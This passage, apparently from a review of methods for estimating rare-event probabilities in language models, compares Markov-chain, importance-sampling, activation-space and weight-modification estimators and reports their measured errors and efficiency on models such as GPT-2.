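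One of their methods runs a Markov chain whose target is the input distribution multiplied by exp(M/τ), where M is the model's score for the chosen token and τ is a temperature. At each step, the chain replaces one input token, using the gradient to favour replacements that should raise the score. The final estimate is an average of importance weights, whose normalising constant comes from the same samples by the average of 1/w. Written out, this is the share of samples that produce the token, with each sample weighted by exp(−M/τ). It is a ratio of two averages, so it isn't exactly unbiased. (The last line of the published pseudocode inverts the weight, but the formula in the text is correct.)

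The other importance sampler gives each input position its own distribution. It did better on the one-layer model, while the Markov chain did better on the larger two, where interactions between tokens matter more. On the four-layer model, the chain's typical error was a factor of about 5, compared with 14 for guessing the same probability for every token. Wu and Hilton measured both errors after applying a correction that they fitted using the known answers.

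That correction also hid a common failure. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) show that both importance samplers often return exactly zero for the rarest tokens because they never find an input that produces them. Parulekar and Liu instead search the model's internal activations, combining multilevel splitting with Langevin steps. This mostly avoids zero estimates, but the chain samples from a distribution fitted to the activations rather than their true distribution. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to errors in that fit, not to poor mixing.

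Later work has moved from single tokens to whole responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question. For most questions, importance sampling with 1,000 responses gave estimates that agreed with those from direct sampling with 10,000.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, obtain a proposal by changing the language model's weights until it produces the rare event more often. They tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. In the setting where they could best check the estimates, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than 10⁻⁷, including the computation for training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16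 of the true probability. A competing method that explores responses with a Markov chain found no examples of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the chain's small, local changes.

Markov chains have worked better on language models when the random input is continuous. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turn a vector of Gaussian numbers into a prompt by choosing the nearest tokens in another model's embedding space. They make the tested model's answers deterministic, then run subset simulation with the component-wise move on the Gaussian vector. The method needs only the model's responses, so they could apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open-weight models. It estimated the probability of extremely long responses with as few as 200 model calls. These probabilities apply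 to the constructed prompts, which can differ greatly from what users type. Eshra and colleagues caution against reading them as failure rates in deployment.
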